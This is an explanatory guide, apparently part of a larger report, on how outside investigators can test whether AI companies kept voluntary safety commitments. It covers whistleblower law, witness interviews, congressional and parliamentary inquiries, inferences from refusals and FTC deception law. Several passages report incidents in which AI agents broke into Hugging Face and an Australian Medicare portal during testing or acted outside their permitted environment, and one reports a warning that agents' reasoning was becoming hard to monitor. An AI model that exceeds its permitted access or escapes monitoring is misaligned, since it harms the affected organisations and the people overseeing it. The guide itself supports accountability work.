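The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but it is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley tried to speed it through by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) came out. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January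 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The bill would protect former employees and contractors who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Breaking a promise to run virus tests on a very capable model would fit this description, but a shortfall in research computing power would be hard to describe that way. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own employer as recipients of these warnings. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, though reinstatement would be of little use to someone who resigned two years ago.

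The European Commission has launched a tool that lets technology workers confidentially report illegal conduct to the authorities, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Reports of breaches of the EU AI Act go to the Commission's AI Office. EU whistleblower law covers people who have left the job where they learned of a breach. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so a report that a company broke a 2023 promise may not describe anything that was illegal at the time.

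| Protection | What a person can report | To whom | Does it cover former staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | A suspected violation of law, in confidence | Officials and lawyers | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | SEC staff | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, some people inside the company | The definition does not mention them |
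| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (still a bill) | A substantial and specific danger, a security vulnerability or a violation of federal AI-related law | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer | Yes |
| EU AI Office's tool | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The AI Office | Yes |

Nearly all whistleblower protections exclude interviews with academics, journalists or non-profit evaluators. EU law does protect some public disclosures, for example where the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, but a private interview about an old promise would rarely qualify. A former employee could therefore be protected when speaking to an official but not when giving the same account to a private investigator. The investigator should explain this before the interview and suggest that the witness consult their own lawyer, and should not use the word "whistleblower" to reassure them.

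### How to interview a former employee

Investigators should collect the dated documents before they interview a former employee. A launch announcement, a published safety report and an archived copy of the policy may already establish half the timeline. The witness can often add dates from personal records, such as those of a flight or their last day at work. Investigators should let the witness tell the story once without seeing the documents, then go through any differences between the two. If the investigator first says that the tests ended on 4 June, the witness may sincerely start to remember that date.

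Witnesses should give their accounts separately, and the investigator should ask each one whom they have discussed the events with. Suppose a test was initially equally likely to have been late or on time, and each witness is right 80% of the time. One witness who says it was late raises the probability to 80%. A second who independently agrees raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second is only repeating what the first told them, the probability stays at 80%. Former colleagues from a small safety team often stay friends, so six matching accounts from them may be much weaker evidence than six independent ones.

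The notes should also separate what each witness saw or did from what somebody else told them. In her deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati could say first-hand what Altman had told her about a model's safety review, but she had only his word for what the lawyers had decided. Witnesses may not notice when they switch between the two, so "How do you know that?" is worth asking after almost every important answer.

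Investigators should also note a former employee's possible motives. The person may still own shares in the company, work for a competitor or be angry about a dismissal. Murati went on to found a rival AI company, which is a reason to check her account against documents but not to reject it. Motive can also count in a witness's favour. Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing OpenAI's terms, and people seldom risk that much for a complaint they don't believe.

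A detail that lets readers check an anonymous claim may also identify the person who made it. If only four people attended the release meeting, "someone at the meeting" is barely anonymous to the company. The investigator can know the witness's name, confirm their job and dates of employment, and publish only that they had direct knowledge, but readers then have to trust the investigator. It is better if the account leads to evidence that can be checked. For example, if the witness gives the title of a report or the date of an email, the investigator can request the document from the company without mentioning a witness.

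### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later The Washington Post reported that the company had rushed the model's internal safety tests through in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said, "We basically failed at the process." Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated the claim about the rushed tests in its review of the commitments' first year.

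OpenAI told the Post it had not cut corners, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, agreed that the tests had taken a single week. This person said that was enough time to complete them but admitted the schedule was squeezed. There was therefore little dispute about how long the tests took, only about whether a week was long enough.

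Whether a week of testing was enough for GPT-4o is mainly a question for an adequacy review. The White House commitments required testing but set no minimum length, so a week of tests that ended before the release could satisfy the wording. OpenAI could also have argued that GPT-4o was not powerful enough to be covered. Showing a clear breach would require evidence such as a record that staff never ran a promised test, or finished one after the release on 13 May.

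The party is a useful detail because an investigator could compare the date of the invitation with the dates of the final test results and the approval. But a company can plan a party and still be willing to cancel the launch. It would be more revealing to know whether anyone asked for a delay, who answered, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results.

The investigator should also ask what the whistleblower meant by "We basically failed at the process." If they meant that staff skipped a step in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the investigator should find out which step and look for it in the December 2023 version. If they meant that everyone was exhausted and the work suffered, that is a serious criticism but probably not a broken commitment. The investigator should also ask whether the whistleblower ran any of the tests or heard about them from colleagues.

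The published evidence strongly supports the claim that OpenAI hurried the tests, since someone on the team responsible for them accepted the main fact, but it does not establish that the company broke a commitment. Both sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge what either had to gain. Documents would be far better evidence than a third anonymous opinion.

### Former staff who spoke publicly in 2026

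Former employees were much more visible in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned of the dangers in posts that drew worldwide attention. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the former staff described a reckless culture in which companies were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

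These are informed opinions about the future and about how the companies work, and the council called the hearing to help it write laws. They do little to establish whether a company kept a particular promise. An investigator would need to ask Coxon which decision he considered reckless, when the company made it, and whether he was there. Kokotajlo could be a good witness to how OpenAI understood its 2023 promises, but he left before GPT-4o launched and could say little about those tests firsthand.

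Before the hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The choice matters legally because the federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports to local officials about suspected violations of law, and public testimony is not confidential. The council is also considering whether to give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by AI companies that break the law. This might bring in more witnesses, but it would not reward someone who knows only about a broken voluntary promise. An investigator would also have to record the possible payment as a motive.

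At the same hearing, council members asked OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer about three safety researchers the company had just fired. According to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, she said she was not involved in the decision but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Her answer was evidence that the policies existed, but by her own account she had no first-hand knowledge of whether the company had followed them in this case.

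The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post on 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

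OpenAI denied this in a statement on 9 October, saying that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement, which does not specify what they did. Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers had lost their jobs and had an obvious reason to defend themselves, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny punishing people who helped an outside investigator.

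An investigator could check one claim in their letter. The researchers wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives), according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, there should be emails or meetings to support it, and a director could confirm it without revealing any technical secret. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others in November, so it did not pull back completely.

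Whatever the reason for the firings, other staff will probably be more careful about talking to investigators. Hindustan Times reported in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that OpenAI's security officers had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to disappear. Disappearing messages can protect a witness, but they destroy the dated record that might later support the witness's account. An investigator can reduce this problem by writing up each conversation the same day, asking the witness to correct the note, and keeping the only copy somewhere the company cannot inspect.

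## Witnesses and companies that refuse, and what may be concluded

An investigator without compulsory powers should expect refusals from companies as well as witnesses, though few companies refuse outright. More often they reply late, answer only some of the questions, send a less prominent executive or point to material they have already published. Lawmakers in the United States and Australia received all of these responses from AI companies in 2026.

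### Requests that a company may decline

After the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the US Congress sent at least four letters to AI companies between 31 July and 10 August 2026:

| Date | Senders | Recipients | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | OpenAI | A briefing, with no deadline |
| 10 August | 29 House members, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui | OpenAI | The logs, and answers to 23 questions by 24 August |
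| 10 August | 22 House members, also led by Casar and Matsui | Anthropic | The logs, and answers to a similar list by 24 August |
| 10 August | Senator Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | A pause in development, based on the companies' own safety commitments |

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the request for a briefing, and The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* describes the other letters. The Next Web's tally is higher, with three House letters and two Senate letters besides the briefing request. But Casar addressed one of his three letters to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings. Some senators also wrote to the government rather than to companies, as five Democrats did on 3 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

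Rep. Greg Casar and his co-signers belonged to the minority party, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. OpenAI answered him on 31 August, a week after his deadline, and Anthropic also replied, but neither released the logs. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that Anthropic did not fully answer most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its permitted environment. This is a critic's assessment, but his office linked to both replies, so readers can check it.

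Only two of the 23 questions to OpenAI directly concerned whether the company had followed its own safety framework. In question 11 of the letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), the members asked how the models had been classified under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at what level, on what date and by whom. They also asked which safeguards that level required and whether they were in place before the test began. The question was well chosen, because a level, a date and a yes or no would be of little use to a hacker or a competitor but could show whether the company had followed its policy. On 2 September Casar's office listed the question among those OpenAI had not answered, with a new deadline of 15 September.

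Question 22 had a promising subject but was poorly worded. The members wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk, but without the safeguards its framework prescribed against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI's reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. According to the letter, OpenAI admitted that same month that it had no robust tests for that ability.

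If this account is right, OpenAI excused itself from a safeguard because its model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure. The members then asked what steps it was "taking to comply", which invited an answer about its plans. An investigator would do better to ask what evidence OpenAI had in February that the model lacked this autonomy, and who accepted that evidence. Akin's *Senate Intelligence Chair Probes AI Companies* (2023) describes letters that Senator Mark Warner sent to 13 AI companies in August 2023, which were also mostly about the future. He urged the companies to do more, though some of them had made their voluntary commitments only weeks earlier.

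Requests from more powerful lawmakers followed in September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. OpenAI's spokesman replied to his inquiry and another senator's that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. A published report can be a good answer to the questions it covers. An investigator who gets this response should ask which page answers each question, because any question without a page is one the company has declined to answer.

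*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a preservation demand. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* sets out the terms. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications about the incident, protect from retaliation any staff who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that this was safe.

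*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) called the demand a "formal legal notice", but the demand was not a court order. It had force mainly because the attorneys general said OpenAI may have broken laws they enforce. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect a lawsuit, which meant it had a duty to keep the relevant records.

The demand covered records about the incident, probably including how OpenAI classified the models and secured the test. It is hard to argue that it also covered the compute accounts of 2023 or the tests of GPT-4o. The demand still helps private investigators, because OpenAI could not easily excuse the loss of records about the incident as routine deletion.

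### The Australian hearings

Two Australian parliamentary committees sought evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week, after news that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. A Senate committee asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in writing to appear on 1 October. Both companies declined because the invitations had arrived late in the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Anthropic asked for another date.

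On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a separate joint parliamentary committee. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon read a statement to the waiting reporters but took no questions from them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He gave his evidence in public, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* includes a picture of him answering questions on the parliament's YouTube channel. The public did not hear Altman's own account or any answers to reporters' questions.

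Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt, including defiance of a summons, with a fine or up to six months in prison. A committee could summon OpenAI's staff in Australia or demand records from a local subsidiary, but it has little practical power over people abroad, such as Altman in California. Kwon's appearance was therefore effectively voluntary. OpenAI had strong reasons to send someone, since the government was considering both new rules and whether the hack had broken Australian law.

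Kwon admitted that OpenAI learned in August that its model had reached non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", which suggests that it had no settled rule about when to tell the victims.

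Kwon also gave the committee a figure that bears on the 20% compute pledge. He said the share of OpenAI's total computing power used for alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". When five US senators asked for a percentage in 2024, he had reaffirmed the pledge but given no figure.

A low double-digit share looks like a shortfall against Altman's August 2024 wording, which was at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts, unless other safety work makes up the difference. It might be more than enough under the original pledge. If OpenAI's total compute has grown fivefold since July 2023, 12% of it is three times what that pledge required. An investigator would need to know what the share was before it increased, when the increase began and which projects Kwon was counting.

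In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave more notice, publishing its letters to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 September for a session on 13 October (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, UK Parliament, 2026). All four companies sent representatives, who had to respond immediately to evidence that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had just given (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, UK Parliament, 2026). The longer notice may not explain why they came, but it meant they could not use short notice as an excuse, which had worked in Canberra. Because the committee had published the invitations, people would also have noticed if a company stayed away.

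Witnesses who attend a hearing may still not answer the question. At the New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Speaker Julie Menin questioned company representatives under oath and asked them to commit not to release a model that failed an internal test, or an evaluation by a third party the company had not chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not launch models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Her answer left the decision with OpenAI, so an investigator should record that she did not give the commitment.

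### Four inquiries outside AI

Investigators of sport and policing have faced refusals for much longer. In March 2006 the commissioner of Major League Baseball asked George Mitchell, a former US senator, to investigate players' use of steroids and similar drugs. Mitchell could not subpoena anyone, and the players' union discouraged its members from talking to him. According to his report, he wrote to every active player asking for information and none came forward in response. His team tried to contact almost 500 former players, and 68 agreed to an interview.

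Even so, the report Mitchell published on 13 December 2007 named 89 players, by the usual count. Federal prosecutors had supplied his most important witnesses. Kirk Radomski, a former New York Mets clubhouse employee, had sold drugs to many players, and cheques and shipping records supported parts of his account. He had pleaded guilty to distributing steroids, and his plea agreement required him to cooperate with Mitchell. Prosecutors also arranged for Brian McNamee, a personal trainer, to talk. The clubs and the commissioner's office provided more than 115,000 pages of documents, and the commissioner could order their staff to help.

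Mitchell's best evidence about the players came from the people who supplied their drugs. If everyone at an AI company refuses to talk, someone investigating its old promise can likewise turn to its outside evaluators, but will have no prosecutor to send witnesses.

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) governs most American college sport by agreement with its members. When its roughly 1,100 colleges join, they accept a duty to cooperate with its investigations, and this duty extends to their staff and athletes. The NCAA can punish a refusal as a separate offence. Since reforms adopted in 2018, its panels can also count the refusal against the person when deciding the original charge.

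The University of Miami case showed how much this duty could produce. In its decision of October 2013, the NCAA reported that its staff had conducted 118 interviews with 81 people about gifts from a wealthy supporter of the university's teams. But the duty did not bind outsiders, so the NCAA had paid the supporter's lawyer to question two of them under oath in his bankruptcy case, where she could use subpoenas. An outside law firm criticised the arrangement in February 2013, and the NCAA discarded the evidence obtained that way.

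AI companies have accepted no comparable duty. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry group, could in principle ask its members to accept one. But a college that leaves the NCAA gives up the competitions its teams play in, whereas an AI company that left the Forum could keep selling its models. Unless a company would lose something by leaving, it can quit to escape the duty when an investigator needs its cooperation.

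The Hillsborough Independent Panel had no power to summon witnesses and depended on documents. The British government appointed it in January 2010 to oversee the release of official records about a crush at a Sheffield football ground in April 1989, and to explain what they added to public understanding. The crush killed 96 Liverpool supporters, and the toll later rose to 97. More than 80 organisations and individuals gave the panel over 450,000 pages of documents.

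In its report of 12 September 2012, the panel found that the police had substantially amended 164 officers' statements. In 116 of them, the changes removed or altered comments unfavourable to the force. The panel needed no confession to establish this, because both versions of the statements had survived. Three months later the High Court quashed the original inquest verdicts.

The panel succeeded largely because public bodies held most of the records and the government had committed to releasing them. Earlier inquiries had also collected much of the material. No minister has made a similar commitment on behalf of an AI company, and none could simply order a private company's files into an archive. The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the nearest equivalent, though lawyers chose them for a different dispute. An investigator can still copy the panel's method by asking for both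 the drafts and the final version of a safety report and comparing them.

The Daniel Morgan Independent Panel had no compulsory powers either, and its work went much worse. Morgan was a private detective whose murder in south London in March 1987 led to several failed investigations and allegations of police corruption. The Home Secretary announced the panel in May 2013, and it was supposed to finish within about a year of receiving the documents. It published its report on 15 June 2021, after examining more than a million pages.

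The panel blamed its long delays partly on its lack of legal powers and partly on the Metropolitan Police, the London force that held most of the records. The panel and the force argued for years over access to HOLMES, the computer system that held the murder investigation records. The panel concluded that the force had put its reputation first by concealing or denying its failings, and called this a form of institutional corruption.

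The panel's only real substitute for compulsion was political pressure from the Home Office, which could also have converted the inquiry into one with statutory powers. Someone investigating an AI company has nothing similar, and may run out of money while the company is still delaying. It would be sensible to set a date at the start for publishing whatever the evidence supports, with a list of the records still missing, so that the company gains much less by waiting.

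### How much a refusal proves

Drawing an adverse inference means treating a refusal to answer questions or produce documents as evidence against the party that refused. Courts do this cautiously. In US civil cases, jurors may count a party's silence against it when there is other evidence. English criminal courts may sometimes count a defendant's silence against them, but cannot convict on silence alone. A company normally has no duty to answer an academic's request, so its refusal is evidence against it only if companies that broke their commitments refuse more often than those that kept them.

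Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that a company broke its promise or kept it. If 80% of companies in breach would refuse a request, and 60% of compliant companies would too, a refusal barely changes the picture:

P(breach | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%

If only 10% of compliant companies would refuse, the same refusal is strong evidence:

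P(breach | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%

The starting estimate matters too. In this table, 80% of companies in breach would refuse throughout:

| Probability of breach before the refusal | After it, if 60% of compliant companies would refuse | After it, if 10% would |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. An investigator can get a rough idea of them by asking several companies the same question. If nine give the date their tests ended and the tenth won't, compliant companies evidently don't mind answering. If all ten refuse, they may simply have had the same legal advice.

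Investigators can also read too much into repeated refusals. Three refusals from a company raise the 57% to about 70% only if each one is separate evidence. If the company turns down every outsider as a matter of policy, the second and third refusals add no evidence.

Companies often have innocent reasons to refuse. OpenAI had several in 2026. In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed it about its business practices, Florida sued it, and it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). A cautious lawyer would have advised the company to put as little as possible in writing, whether or not it had kept its safety commitments.

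An investigator can test an innocent reason by making an offer that removes it:

| Reason for refusing | When it is plausible | An offer that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | The answer could become evidence in a live case about the same events | Ask only for facts the company has already given the court, or wait until the case ends |
| Security | The record describes a weakness or a safeguard | Ask for the date and the outcome, or read the record at the company's offices |
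| Legal privilege | The record contains lawyers' advice | Ask for the underlying facts, which privilege does not protect |
| A sale of shares | The company's lawyers are restricting public statements | Agree to publish the answer after the sale |
| Another party's confidentiality | A contract with an evaluator or customer covers the record | Ask the other party for consent |

If a company refuses even after such an offer, its stated reason no longer explains the refusal. Fewer compliant companies would refuse at that point, so the calculation moves from the 60% case towards the 10% case. This makes narrow requests useful. Refusing to open every record of a launch is weak evidence of anything, but a company has few innocent reasons to withhold a single date when no lawsuit is pending and the investigator has promised to keep everything else confidential.

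By this test, OpenAI's failure to answer Casar's question 11 is mixed evidence. Fifteen attorneys general had just told the company that it might have broken the law, so it had an innocent reason not to state in writing whether its safeguards were in place. Giving the date on which it classified the models would have been much less risky. The exchange does not support a finding that OpenAI broke its framework, but an investigator would be right to ask for that date again.

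Refusals by individual witnesses are even weaker evidence. Many of the players who ignored Mitchell presumably had never taken steroids and were following their union's advice. A former AI researcher with shares and a confidentiality agreement has still more reason to stay silent. An investigator should not count that silence against the researcher or the company, and should not name people merely for declining an interview.

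### Publishing the result

Investigators should decide how sure they need to be before reaching any verdict, and state that standard in the report. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. That standard would be risky here, because if an investigator starts at 50%, a single refusal that is very weak evidence of a breach can raise the estimate to 57%. Investigators who can't test a company's evidence in court are safer requiring that a breach be highly likely and supported by at least one document or first-hand witness. A refusal may then add weight to a finding but can never be its only basis.

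Stating the standard of proof also protects the report if a court later reaches a different result. Roger Clemens, a pitcher whom Mitchell named, denied using the drugs, and in June 2012 a jury acquitted him of lying to Congress about it. To convict, the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so the acquittal did not establish that Mitchell was wrong, though some readers will have taken it that way.

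The company should see the case against it before publication. Mitchell offered the players he expected to name a meeting where they could hear the evidence and respond, but almost all declined. Someone investigating an AI company can send it each proposed finding with the supporting evidence, except anything that would identify a confidential witness. Two weeks is usually enough time for the company to check details such as dates.

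The covering letter should ask for any document that would change the finding, because a general denial is hard to test. The investigator should publish the company's reply in full, or at least link to it, and correct any errors it reveals. A live session like the one in the British Parliament is a good test of how well an executive knows the subject, but a written reply is better for facts that someone has to look up.

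Right of reply also reduces the risk of a defamation claim. In the United States, a large AI company would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the investigator knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is harder to prove against an investigator who asked for corrections and made them. English law is harder on publishers, who generally have to prove that what they wrote was true or rely on another defence, such as publication in the public interest, though a company suing in England must show serious financial loss. Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend, so a small organisation should take legal advice before publishing.

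Careful wording also helps. A document can prove that "the company finished the test 16 days after the release", but "the company lied about its testing" also requires proof of what someone knew. It is safe to report that the company declined to answer, if that is true, but not to hint that it refused because it was guilty.

Witnesses can be sued too. Clemens sued McNamee for defamation in 2008, partly over what McNamee had told Mitchell. A judge dismissed most of the case, in part because McNamee had talked to Mitchell under pressure from federal prosecutors. A former employee who volunteers information about an AI company could not count on that protection.

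For each promise, the investigator should reach one of three verdicts: kept, broken or cannot be determined. "Kept" needs positive evidence, just as "broken" does. If nobody has found a breach but the company has shown no record of the test it promised, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

That verdict is useful only if it names the missing evidence and explains why it is missing. The company may have withheld a record, the record may no longer exist, or the promise may be too vague for any record to settle. Only in the case of a withheld record could the company resolve the question tomorrow. On the evidence in Casar's letters, a verdict on whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack might read:

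> We cannot determine whether OpenAI had the required safeguards in place before the test. Members of Congress asked it this on 10 August 2026, along with when it had classified the models and at what level. According to Representative Casar, OpenAI had not answered by 2 September. The classification record and a dated list of the safeguards would probably settle the question.

Recording a refusal as "cannot be determined" rewards silence, since a company that broke its promise would much prefer that verdict to "broken". This is a real drawback of not having compulsory powers. Marking every refusal as a breach would remove the reward, but it would also condemn compliant companies that had good reasons to refuse. A fairer way to discourage silence is to publish refusals prominently, stating exactly which record was requested, what terms were offered and what reason the company gave. The investigator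 should also be ready to change the verdict if the record later turns up in a lawsuit or a former employee's papers.

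## Compulsory powers that already reach voluntary promises

Government bodies could obtain many of the records that outside investigators can't get. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and the European Commission all demanded information from AI companies in 2026. But they mainly use their powers to demand information to enforce laws, and breaking a promise to the public is not usually illegal in itself. These powers are most likely to cover a voluntary commitment if the company's statements about it deceived customers, or if the commitment helps to show whether the company met a separate legal duty.

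### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which courts generally follow, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, which means likely to affect what those consumers buy or do. The FTC does not need to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

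A single untested release would make the factual claim "We test every model before release" false, but "We aim to test every model before release" could stay true after several untested releases if the company really had that aim. To show that the company didn't have it, the FTC would need evidence of what managers intended, such as a launch plan that left no time for testing.

A promise such as "We will test every model" falls in between. Companies change their plans, and failing to follow one does not prove that the original statement was misleading. The case becomes much stronger if a company stops testing but leaves the promise on its website, because customers will take it as a description of what the company does now. Anthropic openly withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, so it would be hard to argue that the old wording misled anyone after that.

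The FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives, and a correct explanation further down the page may not cure a misleading headline. The summary of OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge implied that the Superalignment team would get 20% of the compute, which could well have misled a reasonable reader. But it would be hard to show that this impression was material, since probably few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its chips among research teams.

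The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, though a company can try to rebut this. Business customers count as consumers, and a bank choosing an AI supplier may care about tests that a student would never read about. But materiality has little to do with how much harm a broken promise could cause. For example, a promise to guard a powerful model's weights may matter less to customers than a promise about their own data, even though thieves who stole the model could do enormous damage.

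| Statement | What would make it misleading | Is it material? | Strength of a deception case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We test every model before release" | One untested release | Probably, as an express claim about safety | Strong |
| "We aim to test every model before release" | Proof that the company had no such aim | Possibly | Weak |
| "We are dedicating 20% of our compute to this team" | Records showing that the company never planned to | Doubtful for customers | Weak |
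| "An outside auditor has checked our controls" | No such audit | Probably for business customers | Strong |

Companies sometimes turn a promise into a factual claim when they report on their progress. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) collected updates in November 2024 from the original signatories of the White House commitments, who said they were running internal and external security tests on their latest systems before release. That claim describes existing practice, so dated records could prove it false. The article appeared in a subscription news service for lawyers, which few ordinary customers read, so the FTC would prefer to find the same claim on a product page.

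Outsiders can report a suspected deception to the FTC, but they can't make it act. Miller describes a complaint in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI had failed to meet its reporting commitments and had not put effective testing in place. An investigator who has compared a company's exact wording with dated evidence can send the FTC a much more useful complaint than someone who only suspects carelessness.

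The FTC can treat a company's breach of its own published policy as deception, as it did in the case Google settled over Buzz. Google's privacy policy said the company would ask for consent before using people's information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. In February 2010, Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail users' information for Buzz without asking them, and that this made the policy deceptive.

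Google settled in 2011 and paid no fine. It agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices again and to accept independent privacy audits for 20 years. In August 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had broken this agreement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can fine one that breaks an earlier order. An AI company's first case might therefore cost it little, but the order would turn its promise into a legal duty with outside checks.

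### Whether signing the Accord creates liability

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House Accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. The companies made their commitments in public, so the FTC could act if they break them. Cato broadly welcomes this, because companies stay free to choose their methods and auditors while the government can still punish those that don't comply.

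Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the company from legal action. It asks which sanctions the government could use, and whether it would wait for a court ruling or a settlement before imposing them. It worries that an administration could use this vagueness to punish a company it disliked.

The argument is right in principle, since a signed public statement can deceive customers as easily as an advertisement. But the Accord's wording would make a case difficult. Its four layers set out what companies "should" do, and the FTC would also have to persuade a court that customers cared whether an independent board committee met.

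Later statements about compliance are probably a greater legal risk to the companies. If a company announces in January 2027 that it has hired its external auditor when it has not, nobody needs to define "robust" to show that the announcement was false. A company that announces nothing is much safer. This is a weakness of relying on deception law, because it gives companies a reason to publish less and to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

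### How a civil investigative demand works

A civil investigative demand is a subpoena-like order that the FTC can issue before any lawsuit. It usually goes through these steps:

1. The commissioners approve a resolution authorising the investigation, and one of them signs the demand. Staff cannot issue it on their own.
2. The demand states what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law it may have violated. It can require documents, physical items, written answers, reports and testimony under oath.
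3. The recipient's lawyers meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days. They often negotiate over the search terms, the period covered and the deadlines.
4. A recipient that still objects can ask the commissioners to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The petition and the ruling are generally public.
5. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The judge mainly considers whether the FTC has authority over the subject, whether the demand is clear enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant.
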